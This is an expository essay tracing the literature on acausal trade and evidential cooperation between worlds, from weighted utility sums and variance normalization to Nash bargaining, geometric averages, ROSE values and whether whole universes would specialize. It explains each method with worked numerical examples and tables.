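Slight differences between worlds remove exact ties, but the division remains very sensitive to the weight. In the earlier population of worlds with spread s, the weight must be accurate to about one part in 80 if s = 1, and about one part in 8,000 if s = 0.01, to bring the share that serves P within half a percentage point of 50 percent. Treutlein's uniqueness result holds for a very slightly curved frontier, but the people living in those worlds would hardly notice the difference from a tie.

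### Normalizing by variance

The theorem on equal slopes requires common weights but does not determine them. Oesterheld had suggested scaling each utility function so that all have the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend this method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) because it gives everyone an "equal say". In their model, as Treutlein describes it, people submit utility functions as votes. Equal variance then makes every voter equally likely to change the winning option, under strong assumptions about how little anybody knows in advance.

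Players with an equal say may gain unequally, and some may not gain at all. Treutlein constructs a game in which two players each have two actions, and each player's utility is the sum of what both players' chosen actions contribute to it.

| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Utility of player 1 | Utility of player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | −3 | −1 | −4 |
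| b | a | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b | b | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Switching from a to b lowers a player's own utility by 1, whatever the other does, so players acting for themselves both choose a and get 0. To measure the variance, Treutlein treats the four outcomes as equally likely. Player 1's average utility is −2 and player 2's is 1, but the variances are equal, so normalization does not change their relative scale. The normalized sum is largest in the third row, where player 1 gets −1, although she could have had 0 by staying out. Treutlein argues that even people who know very little about the deal in advance will have some beliefs about whether it benefits them, and that those who expect a loss will not take part.

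The example has a weakness: it violates the assumption in Treutlein's formal set-up that some outcome makes every player better off. None of the four outcomes gives Player 1 more than 0, so she does best with no deal. A defender of variance normalization could reply that no method should be applied here, because there is no bargain to make.

A small change to the three-world example answers the reply. Suppose World 3 yields 1.01 for P instead of 1, and each world is equally likely to serve either value. P's utility then varies slightly more than Q's, so dividing each utility by its standard deviation gives P a relative weight of about 0.992. World 3's threshold is now about 0.990, so World 3 goes to P. P gets 1,410 and Q gets 400, though Q's supporters would have 1,100 without a deal. The swap between Worlds 1 and 2 would have given each side 300 more than it had without a deal. Q's supporters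 instead lose 700 because variance normalization sets P's weight about 0.1 percent above the threshold.

Treutlein concludes that the players should first choose a point on the frontier, favouring the Nash bargaining solution, and work out the weights afterwards if they want them. On a flat stretch, maximizing the weighted sum does not single out the chosen point, just as Koopmans's prices do not. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* includes the same qualification, that Pareto outcomes are equivalent to maximizing a normalized sum "modulo resolving ties". Armstrong had also worked with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord on a principled way to normalize each utility function separately, and he concedes that this work failed in a certain sense.

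### Why the first units are cheap

Much of Treutlein's paper concerns values with diminishing returns, where the gains from a deal have a different source. He traces the idea to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2012), in *Marginal charity*, observes that people and firms choose prices, qualities and locations to maximize some private gain, and that these choices usually differ from the ones that would be best for everyone. 80,000 Hours' *Tiny steps towards an incrementally better world* (2013) explains that when the private gain varies smoothly, a small step away from its maximum barely reduces it but may help other people a lot. One of Hanson's examples is a developer who adds another floor to an apartment block in a city that needs taller buildings.

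Each further step of this method costs more and helps less, and 80,000 Hours doubts that anyone could usefully spend more than about 5 percent of their income on it.

A civilization that serves only its own value is at the top of such a curve. Suppose it has one unit of resources, and each value's utility is the square root of what it receives. If the civilization gives 1 percent of its resources to another value, its own utility falls from 1 to about 0.995 and the other value's rises from 0 to 0.1, a gain about 20 times the loss. If it gives only 0.01 percent, the ratio is about 200. Two such civilizations with different values do best by each splitting its resources evenly, which gives each value a total utility of √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, instead of 1.

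The two worlds in that case are identical. With linear values, a world loses as much by giving up the first unit as the last, so when each unit serves only one value, worlds can gain from a deal only if their relative yields differ.

### How the gains shrink with belief

Treutlein's model of types covers cases where civilizations are unsure how many others have different values and would cooperate. When there are very many players, what a civilization produces in its own world makes almost no difference to its total. It gains from a deal if what it expects from the other types exceeds what it loses because everyone of its own type is also giving resources away. The gain is weighted by how common it thinks the other types are, and the loss by how common it thinks its own type is. Doubting that the other types will cooperate has the same effect as believing they are rarer.

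In a 2017 post in the series *Acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong noticed that agents' gains from trade can shrink faster than their belief that the other exists, which he called a "double decrease". In his model, raising the other agent's utility by x costs x²/2, so the marginal cost is x. If both agents certainly exist, each gives 1 and has a net gain of 0.5. If each thinks the other exists with probability q, each gives help only until the marginal cost reaches q. Each then gives q, receives q with probability q, and has an expected net gain of q²/2. Halving q cuts this gain to a quarter, because each agent is half as likely to receive help and receives half as much when it does.

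Treutlein finds nearly the same pattern for square-root utilities, and a much slower decline for logarithmic ones. The table uses his formulas for two equally common types, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case. The last column adds linear values for comparison, where each side controls worlds that yield 4 for the other value and 1 for its own. Each entry shows the share of resources given to the other value, followed by the gain compared with no deal.

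| Belief that another player is of the other type | Square root | Logarithm | Linear, yields of 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50%, gain 41% | 50%, gain 93% | 100%, gain 300% |
| 25% | 10%, gain 5.4% | 25%, gain 30% | 100%, gain 33% |
| 10% | 1.2%, gain 0.6% | 10%, gain 9.4% | nothing |
| 1% | 0.01%, gain 0.005% | 1%, gain 0.7% | nothing |

With diminishing returns, each side gives away part of its resources, and that share falls smoothly as its belief in the other type falls. With linear values, each side gives away everything when that belief is above 20 percent and nothing when it is below. This matches Finnveden's test for paperclip and staple makers, with beliefs in place of influence. At 25 percent the product is 4 × 4 × ⅓ × ⅓, or about 1.8, and at 20 percent it is exactly 1. As in that test, the allocation jumps at a point where neither side gains or loses.

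Whether the gain is larger in the linear or the curved case depends on the worlds' yields. If the yields were 1.1 and 1 instead of 4 and 1, the linear gain would be 10 percent at a belief of 50 percent and would fall to zero at a belief just below 48 percent.

### Shares that matter less, and shared projects

The logarithmic case comes from Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a future that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. In his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argues that a thousandfold growth in resources would weaken the incentive to fight over them. If two parties start with half a unit each and the total grows to 1,000, a party that ends with 900 gains only about 9 percent more, measured in logarithms, than one that ends with 500. Drexler concedes that a fixed logarithmic formula fits people's preferences badly, because it makes doubling a fortune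 worth as much as doubling an ordinary income. He says his argument requires that people judge the outcomes as a single step from where they stand now.

For a party with a linear value, 900 is 80 percent better than 500, and growth in total resources doesn't change that percentage. If all three worlds had a thousand times the resources, Q's supporters would still lose 64 percent of their utility when World 3 went to P. The exact weights therefore matter much more to people with linear values than to people whose values are roughly logarithmic.

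Linear values also allow gains from funding shared goals, even between identical worlds. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people with different goals could trade by moving money from goals that only one of them cares about to goals they share. Suppose two sides each control one unit of resources. Each side gets 1 from spending its unit on its own value, while a unit spent on a shared project gives both sides 0.6. Neither would fund the project alone, but if both do, each gets 1.2 instead of 1.

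The project also removes the tie between two identical worlds at equal weights, where any small error in the weights would devote both worlds to one side's value. At equal weights, the project is worth 1.2 per unit, compared with 1 for either side's own value. Both worlds go to the project at any relative weight between about 0.67 and 1.5, so even a 30 percent error makes no difference to either side.

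## 2022 to 2024: bargaining solutions and geometric averages as a cure for the jumps

Treutlein advises choosing the outcome first and deriving the weights afterwards, which reverses Oesterheld's procedure. The parties compare deals directly instead of searching for weights that lead to a good one. The usual criterion for choosing a deal comes from the mathematician John Nash. In 2022 and 2024, writers on the forum LessWrong went further and proposed replacing the weighted sum with a formula closely related to Nash's.

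### The largest product of gains

The Nash bargaining solution, as Treutlein defines it, is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, among outcomes that leave nobody worse off than without a deal. For two values, the product is

(u_P − d_P) × (u_Q − d_Q),

where u is a value's utility under the deal and d its utility without one.

Suppose P's supporters control a share q of World 3 in the three-world example, and Q's supporters control the rest. Without a deal, P gets 100 + 1,000q and Q gets 1,100 − 1,000q, so at q = 0.3 P gets 400 and Q gets 800. On the straight middle stretch of the frontier the two utilities add up to 1,800, so a deal creates 600 to divide. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains. Gains of 200 and 400 have a product of 80,000, gains of 250 and 350 have 87,500, and gains of 300 each have 90,000,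 the maximum. The Nash solution is therefore 700 for P and 1,100 for Q.

P gets 400 of its 700 from World 1, so it needs 300 units of World 3, which is what its supporters control. The same holds for every q:

| Share q of World 3 held by P's supporters | P and Q without a deal | Nash solution for P and Q | Relative weights L that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 1,100 | 400 and 1,400 | 0.25 to 1 |
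| 0.3 | 400 and 800 | 700 and 1,100 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 600 and 600 | 900 and 900 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 800 and 400 | 1,100 and 700 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,100 and 100 | 1,400 and 400 | 1 to 4 |

For any q strictly between 0 and 1, only equal weights fit, and they fit every other division of World 3 just as well.

P gets exactly the share q because the swap between Worlds 1 and 2 benefits both sides equally. If World 2 yielded only 2 for Q, P would gain 300 from the swap and Q would gain 100. At q = 0.3 the Nash solution would then be 600 and 1,000, a gain of 200 each, and P's supporters would have to give 100 of their 300 units in World 3 to Q. World 3 serves as money here, since a unit of it is worth the same to both sides. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a post in a 2024 series by the LessWrong writer StrivingForLegibility, generalizes the point. If the parties have enough of some resource to compensate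 each other for any move between outcomes, the frontier becomes completely flat, and the Nash solution amounts to maximizing the surplus and splitting it equally. So a large tied world makes bargaining easier, even though it causes the problems with a weighted sum.

The Nash solution also settles Oesterheld's cake problem, which weights could not. The three players start with utilities of 3, 3 and 1. The product of their gains is largest when player 1 gets about 2.42 vanilla cakes, player 2 gets 1.67 strawberry cakes, and player 3 gets the rest, for utilities of about 4.83, 6.67 and 1.92. Multiplying player 2's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the division stays the same, whereas the division with equal gains shifted sharply under the same rescaling. The weights that fit this outcome are again 2 : 1 : 4, at which both flavours are tied.

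### Reasons to expect this solution, and its continuity

Agents who never meet need a reason to expect others to settle on the same formula. Treutlein's reason is that the Nash bargaining solution follows from a few simple axioms. Three are Pareto optimality, independence from how the parties scale their utility functions, and equal treatment of players regardless of their labels. The fourth, which he credits to Lensberg (1988), is multilateral stability: if some players' utilities stay fixed at the agreed level and the others renegotiate what remains, they reach the same result as before. Treutlein also notes that in models where players take turns making offers, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the risk of a breakdown at each step goes to zero. He adds that searches for academic papers find over ten times as many on the Nash solution as on its main alternative, though he concedes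 that this may reflect Nash's fame and head start.

The Nash solution avoids the jumps because it varies continuously with the feasible set and the disagreement point. Treutlein also takes this result from Lensberg, and he regards continuity as some protection against small mistakes in specifying the problem. In the original example, where Q's supporters control all of World 3, raising World 3's yield for P from 1 to 1.01 made variance normalization give all of World 3 to P, which left Q with 400. Under the Nash solution, the same change moves P from 400 to about 401.5 and Q from 1,400 to about 1,398.5.

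The main alternative is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the largest gain it could have made. StrivingForLegibility writes that the two solutions coincide on a flat frontier, but that depends on which outcomes count toward the largest gain. At q = 0.3, if only outcomes acceptable to both parties count, each could gain at most 600, and the solutions coincide. Treutlein's definition uses each party's best feasible outcome, even if the other party would reject it. Each party's best outcome is worth 1,500 to it, so the largest gains are 1,100 for P and 700 for Q, and P gets about 767 instead of 700.

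Nalebuff (2019) considers a similar choice, between equal gains over the disagreement point and equal sacrifices from the parties' ideal outcomes. He finds it hard to justify one over the other, and observes that on a linear frontier the Nash solution makes the choice unnecessary. At q = 0.3, P's supporters end up 300 above their fallback and 300 below the best deal that Q's supporters would accept, and the same is true in reverse.

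The formula still depends on who counts as a player. Treutlein describes three players, two of whom have the same utility function, who divide a surplus of 1. The Nash solution gives the pair two-thirds of it and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them only half, which he considers a point against Kalai-Smorodinsky. Similarly, if Q's supporters at q = 0.3 are two civilizations and P's are one, the Nash solution maximizes P's gain times the square of Q's, so P gains 200 and Q gains 400. Treutlein also mentions a version that raises each gain to a chosen power, so that stronger parties get more. These powers serve the purpose intended for the weights, and the outcome changes smoothly as they change.

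### Geometric averages in place of sums

Raising utilities to powers and multiplying them gives a weighted geometric average. With a weight of ψ for P and 1 − ψ for Q, it is

G = u_P^ψ × u_Q^(1−ψ).

In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of rational agents, wrote a series of posts arguing that geometric averages are often the right way to combine conflicting aims. *Respecting your local preferences* gives the example of a person two-thirds of whom wants to save the world and one-third of whom wants to play a video game. An arrangement that gives the larger part all the time does not last, and the parts end up bargaining. If each part's utility is proportional to its share of the time, the geometric average weighted by the size of the parts is largest when saving the world gets two-thirds of the time. A weighted sum with the same weights would leave no time for the game.

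Garrabrant's posts consist of definitions, examples and arguments, and he said he was connecting ideas without giving them a firm theoretical basis. His working definition takes the ordinary expected value of each utility function over uncertain outcomes, then combines these expected values with a geometric average. *unpacking geometric rationality*, a restatement from December 2025, builds the idea up from small pieces because its author found the original hard to follow.

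StrivingForLegibility's series proves that if every agent has a positive weight, exactly one outcome maximizes the geometric average, and that outcome moves continuously as the weights change. The proofs assume a finite number of agents, a feasible set that is convex and bounded and includes its boundary, and utilities that are never negative. They also leave out any agent whose utility no choice can affect. The continuity result agrees with a general theorem of optimization that a unique maximizer varies continuously with the parameters of the problem.

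The series also gives a formula for the geometric weights that make a chosen outcome the best one. Take the ordinary weights w that fit the outcome, and let ψ_i be agent i's share of the weighted total:

ψ_i = w_i u_i / Σ_j w_j u_j.

On the middle stretch of the three-world frontier, the ordinary weights are equal and the total is 1,800, so P's utility is 1,800ψ. At the corner (400, 1,400), any L from 0.25 to 1 is possible, so the formula gives values of ψ from 0.067 to 0.222. The table compares the two methods when both give P the same weight, with zero as the baseline for utility.

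| P's weight | P and Q under the weighted sum | P and Q under the geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 and 1,500 | 400 and 1,400 |
| 0.30 | 400 and 1,400 | 540 and 1,260 |
| 0.49 | 400 and 1,400 | 882 and 918 |
| 0.51 | 1,400 and 400 | 918 and 882 |
| 0.70 | 1,400 and 400 | 1,260 and 540 |
| 0.90 | 1,500 and 0 | 1,400 and 400 |

Raising P's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 moves 1,000 units of World 3 under the weighted sum and 36 under the geometric average. In the middle range of weights, each percentage point moves 18 units under the geometric average, so agents could use weight as a currency, as StrivingForLegibility suggests. Under a weighted sum, small transfers of weight would change nothing until one crossed a threshold and moved all of World 3.

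Continuity can fail when agents have zero weight. StrivingForLegibility imagines Alice deciding how much of $100 to keep and how to split another $100 between Bob and Carol, with everyone's utility equal to the money they get. Bob and Carol share their $100 in proportion to their weights, however small those are. As both weights shrink to zero, the split still depends on the ratio between them, so no rule for the case of zero weight makes the outcome continuous. The proposed remedy is to reserve a tiny amount of weight and divide it equally among all the agents.

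### The baseline decides the division

Adding a constant to a value's utility can change which allocation maximizes a product of utilities, but not which one maximizes a weighted sum. The geometric average therefore needs a meaningful zero. It also needs utilities that never fall below zero, because two losses multiplied together would look like a gain.

With equal weights and a baseline of zero for both values, the geometric average gives each value 900, the same as the equal-budget market. Q's supporters would refuse that division if they control all of World 3. Setting the baseline at the disagreement point makes the equally weighted geometric average the same as the Nash solution, which in that case gives P 400 and Q 1,400. In the middle of the frontier, every 10 units added to P's baseline raise P's total by 5. The division changes smoothly with the baseline, but the baseline now matters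 as much as the weights.

The Nash solution varies smoothly with the baseline, but the baseline itself can jump because each side's choices without a deal also go to corners. Suppose that at q = 0.3, World 1 also offers a project that yields 1 for Q and 2 for P per unit. Without a deal, Q's supporters in World 1 are indifferent between this project and their usual one. If they choose the new project, P's fallback is 600 instead of 400, and the Nash solution gives P 800 and Q 1,000. If their usual project yields 1.001 instead of 1, a tenth of a percent more, they choose that one, and P gets about 700.

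The pseudonymous writer Diffractor dealt with fallbacks in a 2022 series on bargaining. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes an earlier proposal, the CoCo value, in which payoffs depend on contests where each side maximizes its own utility minus the other's. A player could then profit by building a device whose only use is to hurt the other player. Having each side maximize only its own utility removes that incentive but, as Diffractor recognized, introduces the discontinuity just described.

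Diffractor's answer is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. When two players can pay each other, one goes first. She picks whatever earns her the most after paying the other just enough to cooperate, and the other keeps the rest of the surplus from the best joint plan. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders. P's supporters, going first, would pay Q's supporters the 0.1 units that the better project is worth to them, so the tiny difference in yield changes the outcome only slightly. Diffractor proves that in such games the values change at most in proportion to the change in payoffs.

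Without money, a ROSE point can be found on the frontier. Each side's maximum is the most it could get without pushing the other below its fallback, and a ROSE point is where a line touching the frontier reaches both maximums at equal distances. At q = 0.3 the maximums are 1,000 for P and 1,400 for Q, and the midpoint of the flat stretch between them gives P 700 and Q 1,100, the same as the Nash solution. On a flat frontier, a ROSE point protects against threats no better than the Nash solution does. At q = 0.5, if Q's supporters can do 100 units of damage to P when no deal is reached, P loses 50 under both. At q = 0.3, the same threat makes P lose 50 under the Nash solution but only 12.5 at the ROSE point, because the frontier bends at (400, 1,400) and Q's supporters can demand little more than before.

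A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE points, which Diffractor regards as a difficult issue. When Q's supporters control all of World 3, both (400, 1,400) and (512.5, 1,287.5) qualify. The first stops qualifying as soon as P's supporters control any part of World 3, so players who had chosen it would have to jump to the second. Diffractor had also not managed to prove that games without payments always have such an equilibrium.

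### Preferring a coin toss to either result

Expected utility theory requires independence, and the geometric average violates it. Garrabrant's example is a couple choosing between Atlanta, which Alice prefers, and Boston, which Bob prefers. They also have an 80 percent chance of moving to California, which Bob would like best of all. With no chance of California they would choose Boston, but with that chance they plan on Atlanta if California falls through. The following numbers, made up for illustration, produce this pattern with equal geometric weights:

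| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.302 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.276 |

The obvious objection is that when California falls through, the couple will want to change their minds and would give something up to do so. Garrabrant replies that they will not want to, because they remain committed to the plan they made beforehand. Bob did well in the cases where California worked out, and he accepts a worse result in this one. Oesterheld recommended the same updatelessness for the remote-controlled cake maker, but doubted that humans could manage it.

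The same difficulty arises in World 3. Before a fair coin toss for the whole of it, the equally weighted geometric average of the two expected utilities is 900. After the toss, the utilities are 400 and 1,400, and their geometric average is about 748. People who apply the formula again at that point will ignore the result of the toss and split the world. This is harmless unless splitting wastes resources, but avoiding that waste was the reason for tossing a coin.

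Some readers concluded that independence should stay and the geometric average should go. Peitler shows what keeping independence involves for bargaining. He requires that randomizing over actions never make anyone strictly better or worse off. Together with other standard axioms, this leads to the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales the parties' utilities and adds them up. If each utility is rescaled so that the party's fallback is 0 and its best acceptable outcome is 1, a flat frontier always becomes a line on which the two utilities add up to 1. The axiom that rules out preferring a lottery therefore also leaves the division undecided.

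Garrabrant's critics have a better option, which is to randomize once and then follow an ordinary utility function. Wei Dai had described two AIs, one that wants at least 60 percent of the universe as paperclips and another that wants at least 60 percent as staples. If they merge into one agent that maximizes the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI will refuse to merge. A commenter proposed that they first toss a trusted coin and then build an agent with the winner's goal. Separate worlds cannot share a coin toss, but when many worlds are tied, each can toss its own coin.

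### What each world would have to know

Unlike a weighted sum, a geometric average does not break up into one bracket for each world, because the worth of one more unit for P depends on how much P already has in total. If the people in each world ignore this and maximize the equally weighted geometric average of what their own world produces, every world splits its resources in half, whatever its yields:

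| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 200 | 50 |
| World 2 | 50 | 200 |
| World 3 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 750 | 750 |

The frontier allows 900 each, so applying the formula locally loses all the possible gains from specialization. People must apply it to the totals, which requires estimating the sizes and yields of worlds they will never observe.

Once they know the totals, they could try to return to a simple local rule. The ordinary weights that fit the outcome are ψ_i/u_i, much as a buyer's weight in the linear market was one over their utility. At ψ = 0.51, the weights are 0.51/918 for P and 0.49/882 for Q. Both equal 1/1,800, so World 3 is tied again. If its people estimate P's total at 917 instead of 918, P's weight is about 0.1 percent too high, and the rule assigns all 1,000 units to P. The jump that the geometric average removed therefore returns when people in separate worlds convert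 its result into weights.

People in World 3 do better if they skip the weights and choose their split directly, given what they expect from Worlds 1 and 2. At ψ = 0.51 they should give P 518 units. If they wrongly believe that World 1 produces 440 for P instead of 400, they will give about 498, so a 10 percent error about World 1 shifts only 2 percent of World 3's units.

This works because one group decides for the whole tied world. If World 3 were ten separate worlds of 100 units each, the people in them would face Treutlein's coordination problem again and would need a convention, such as giving P the same 51.8 percent everywhere. The convention would also have to cover near-ties, since worlds whose yields differ by a tenth of a percent would otherwise serve only one value. Splitting a world whose two weighted yields are within 1 percent of each other would lose only about half a percent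 of its weighted output.

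## 2024 to 2026: the claim that whole universes would specialize

Splitting a near-tied world loses little value, but the largest gains should come from worlds that are far from a tie. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred published an introduction to ECL in February 2024, and a companion piece, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), that answers common objections. They give three overlapping reasons to expect large gains from cooperation. A value may have diminishing returns within one light cone (the region that a civilization could ever affect) but not across many, an effect Treutlein had already modelled. A civilization may have a comparative advantage in serving somebody else's value. And one use of resources may serve several values at once.

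Stein-Perlman (2026), in the LessWrong post *Universes can specialize*, considers comparative advantage the most important of these and asks what it implies for our own universe. Suppose someone's value is linear, at least beyond some low threshold, and she can best serve it here by making "widgets". Self-copying probes could claim distant galaxies and fill her share of them with widgets. But there are probably many other universes, some with very different physics, and some much better suited to her value. Ours may be comparatively good at making something that people elsewhere want but she doesn't care about, such as "diamonds". With mature technology, we could simulate other universes to learn what people there value and which of them cooperate. We would then make diamonds, and people elsewhere would serve her value.

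The exchange need not be one-to-one. Someone who makes diamonds earns credit with the people who want them, and can in effect use that credit anywhere. Stein-Perlman concludes that if people mostly get acausal trade right, our universe will consist mostly of "diamonds", whatever those turn out to be.

He had not seen this claim in print, but comments on the post suggested that experts might find it banal. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, told him off the cuff that producing whatever one is comparatively best at is a sort of baseline policy for acausal trade, though other economic considerations might justify departing from it.

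### Comparative advantage inside a single sum

Stein-Perlman himself worries in a footnote that comparative advantage may not matter if everyone maximizes one aggregate utility function instead of trading, especially if that function is roughly linear. The worry is natural because, under the per-world rule, nobody considers what other universes can do.

Comparative advantage nevertheless enters through the thresholds. Consider three universes with equal resources:

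| Universe | Yield for diamond-lovers | Yield for widget-lovers | Threshold weight for diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Ours | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Sorting universes by threshold is the same as sorting them by comparative advantage in diamonds. As the relative weight of the diamond-lovers' value rises, A switches to diamonds first, then our universe, then B. This order depends on the relative yields, so changing the weights changes only how many universes switch.

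Stein-Perlman's main claim holds despite his doubt, but in a weaker form. Our universe is comparatively better at diamonds than B and comparatively better at widgets than A, so the yields alone do not settle what it should make. It makes widgets when the weight on diamonds relative to widgets is 0.3, and diamonds when it is 0.4. Only universes at the ends of the list have a clear specialty, and even they lose it if the weights are extreme. Above 2, all three make diamonds, and comparative advantage doesn't matter. With more than two values there is no single list, but the rule still works because each universe compares all its options at the same weights.

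The same footnote describes deals that people might want to make before learning their own position. For instance, they might shift some power away from values that are common in rich universes, or give each value more influence where it has more at stake. Such deals change the weights, which moves the dividing line along the list without changing the list's order.

A market and a weighted sum differ more in who keeps the gains. In Stein-Perlman's example, Alice badly wants one particular QR code to exist somewhere in your universe. You can't charge her much for it, because other people in your universe would compete to make it until the price fell to its cost. Suppose the code costs 1 unit of resources and is worth 50 to her, and you each start with 100 units that serve either side equally well. With competition, she pays 1 and gains 49, and you gain nothing. If you are the only possible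 maker, the Nash bargaining solution splits the 49 equally, so she pays 25.5. Maximizing a weighted sum means making the code at almost any weights, but it doesn't determine what you should get in return.

### How much universes differ

For a whole universe to make only one good, relative yields must vary more between universes than within them. Stein-Perlman allows for some variety among the "diamonds", partly because different regions may suit different goods. The per-world rule doesn't require a world to be a universe. If galaxies differed as much as universes do, each galaxy would specialize, and every universe would contain a mixture of goods.

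The case for specialization also depends on the type of universe. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality keeps branching into worlds with the same physical laws. Relative yields in branches like ours are probably close to our own, and when worlds are nearly identical, a tiny change in the weights switches most of them from one value to another. Universes with different laws are better candidates for large gains. Emery Cooper, another expert whom Stein-Perlman consulted, thought it plausible that trade with such universes would involve strong comparative advantages, enough that universes should "specialize a bunch". We also know the least about these universes. One commenter on the post could think of only one plausible value that our universe might suit better or worse than others do, the density of independently evolved intelligent species.

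Stein-Perlman mentions disagreements about how much weight to give each universe as a further reason to trade. Suppose two universes have 100 units each, and every unit yields 1 for either P or Q. P's supporters think the first universe accounts for 90 percent of reality and the second for 10 percent, and Q's supporters think the opposite. If both universes split their resources evenly, each side expects 50, counting units by its own percentages. If the first universe serves P and the second serves Q, each side expects 90. The physical yields are the same in both universes, but each side's weighted yield is nine times as high in the universe it gives more weight.

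A commenter on Ebtekar's LessWrong question *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* (2025) doubted that there is any objective way to weight mathematically possible universes. That would make disagreements about the weights hard to resolve, which is a reason to expect this kind of trade to last. The gains are also peculiar, since both sides can expect to benefit only because they disagree. If everyone used the same weights, a universe's weight would multiply its yields for P and Q equally and leave its threshold unchanged.

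### Goods that serve several values

So far each unit of resources has served one value. Suppose instead that three equally weighted values each get 10 from a unit spent on their own private good, and 4 each from a unit spent on a common good. A unit of the common good adds 12 to the weighted sum and a unit of any private good adds only 10, so all resources go to the common good. This is still a corner allocation, but it serves all three values. Each gets 4 per unit, compared with 3.33 if the resources were split equally among the private goods. The allocation is also stable under small changes in the weights. With private goods alone, the three values would be tied, and any extra weight on one would send all resources to its good. With the common good available, that happens only if one value's weight exceeds the others' by more than a third.

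Suppose a world serves two values equally well, and a common good gives each value a fraction c of what it would get from its own good. The common good then gives the highest weighted sum whenever the ratio of the two weights is between (1 − c)/c and c/(1 − c). Even at c = 0.505, which is hardly better than splitting the world in half, the common good is still the best choice if an error makes one weight 2 percent larger than the other.

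Experts disagree about how valuable such goods can be. Cooper expects them to be "a big deal" because many values concern groups of complex minds, so they require some of the same resources and have partly compatible aims. For instance, suppose supporting a mind takes 8 units, giving it what P's supporters want takes 2 more, and giving it what Q's supporters want takes another 2. With 120 units, people could support six minds of P's kind and six of Q's, or ten minds that satisfy both. Here c is 5/6, and the combined minds give the highest weighted sum at any relative weight between 0.2 and 5.

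Stein-Perlman thinks compromise goods are less important than specialization, although he says discussions of acausal cooperation usually focus on compromise. He accepts that some preferences, such as wanting less suffering, leave plenty of room for compromise, but he suspects that rigid ones, such as maximizing paperclips and maximizing staples, mostly don't. If a paperclip is useless as a staple, a compromise good made of both is only an even split, with c = 0.5, and gains nothing.

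Decent common goods, where they exist, help most in near-tied worlds, which are the ones that cause trouble. Suppose every world in the trade calculation's mixed population, half widely differing and half nearly identical, can also make a common good that gives each side 0.6 per unit, compared with 1 for a typical world's private goods. At equal weights, each value then gets 1.31 times what it would get from splitting every world between private goods, up from 1.21 without the common good. If P's weight is 1 percent too high, P gets about 1.32 times that baseline and Q about 1.31, compared with 1.53 and 0.88 without the common good. With either set of weights, the nearly identical worlds all make the common good, while about 70 percent of the widely differing ones still specialize.

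### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought points out that a hybrid good serving two values could at most double what each party gets, even if it were 99.999 percent as good for each as their own favourite. A hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different values. Specialization has no such limit. If two parties each held a universe that was a thousand times better at serving the other's value, a swap would multiply both totals by a thousand.

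Forethought tries to get around the ceiling by looking for goods that everyone values a little in addition to what they value most. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", a stand-in for something everybody values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values consensium a thousandth as much as their own simulations. But if they all choose consensium, each gets a million galaxies of it, which is worth as much to them as a thousand galaxies of their own simulations.

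A fuller version gives each person the utility function

u_i = √x_i + 0.025 y_i + (5 × 10⁻¹²) g,

where x_i is spending on basic comforts, y_i is spending on self-simulations and g is everyone's total spending on consensium. There is $100 trillion to spend in all.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost everything | 0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
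| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

When all 10 billion people act together, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into consensium, which is worth 0.05 to that person, compared with 0.025 for a dollar spent on self-simulations. The two values are equal at 5 billion people, so 4.9 billion cooperators would buy no consensium and 5.1 billion would buy no self-simulations. The allocation again jumps at a threshold, this time in the number of cooperators instead of the relative weight.

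Forethought tentatively concludes that people should spread power widely while improving their ability to coordinate. Each person would prefer to keep simulating themselves while others fund consensium, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can prevent this. It models a contract that takes effect only if 90 percent of people sign. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.001 percent of self-simulations, each signatory would get $900 of benefit for $1, but the contract would almost never take effect. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax. It also thinks ECL would remove the incentive to free-ride, because one person's decision to keep her money is evidence that similar people elsewhere keep theirs.

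If goods of this kind dominated, most universes would make the same thing instead of dividing the work between them. In the example with a million people, consensium adds a thousand times as much to an equally weighted sum as any one person's simulations do. A universe would turn to a private good only if its relative yield for that good were more than a thousand times higher than in the example. This requires some overlap in what people want. Forethought notes that there is no shared good to fund if values diverge completely, and that people will fund it without any trade if their values converge completely.

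### Values that want variety or a particular place

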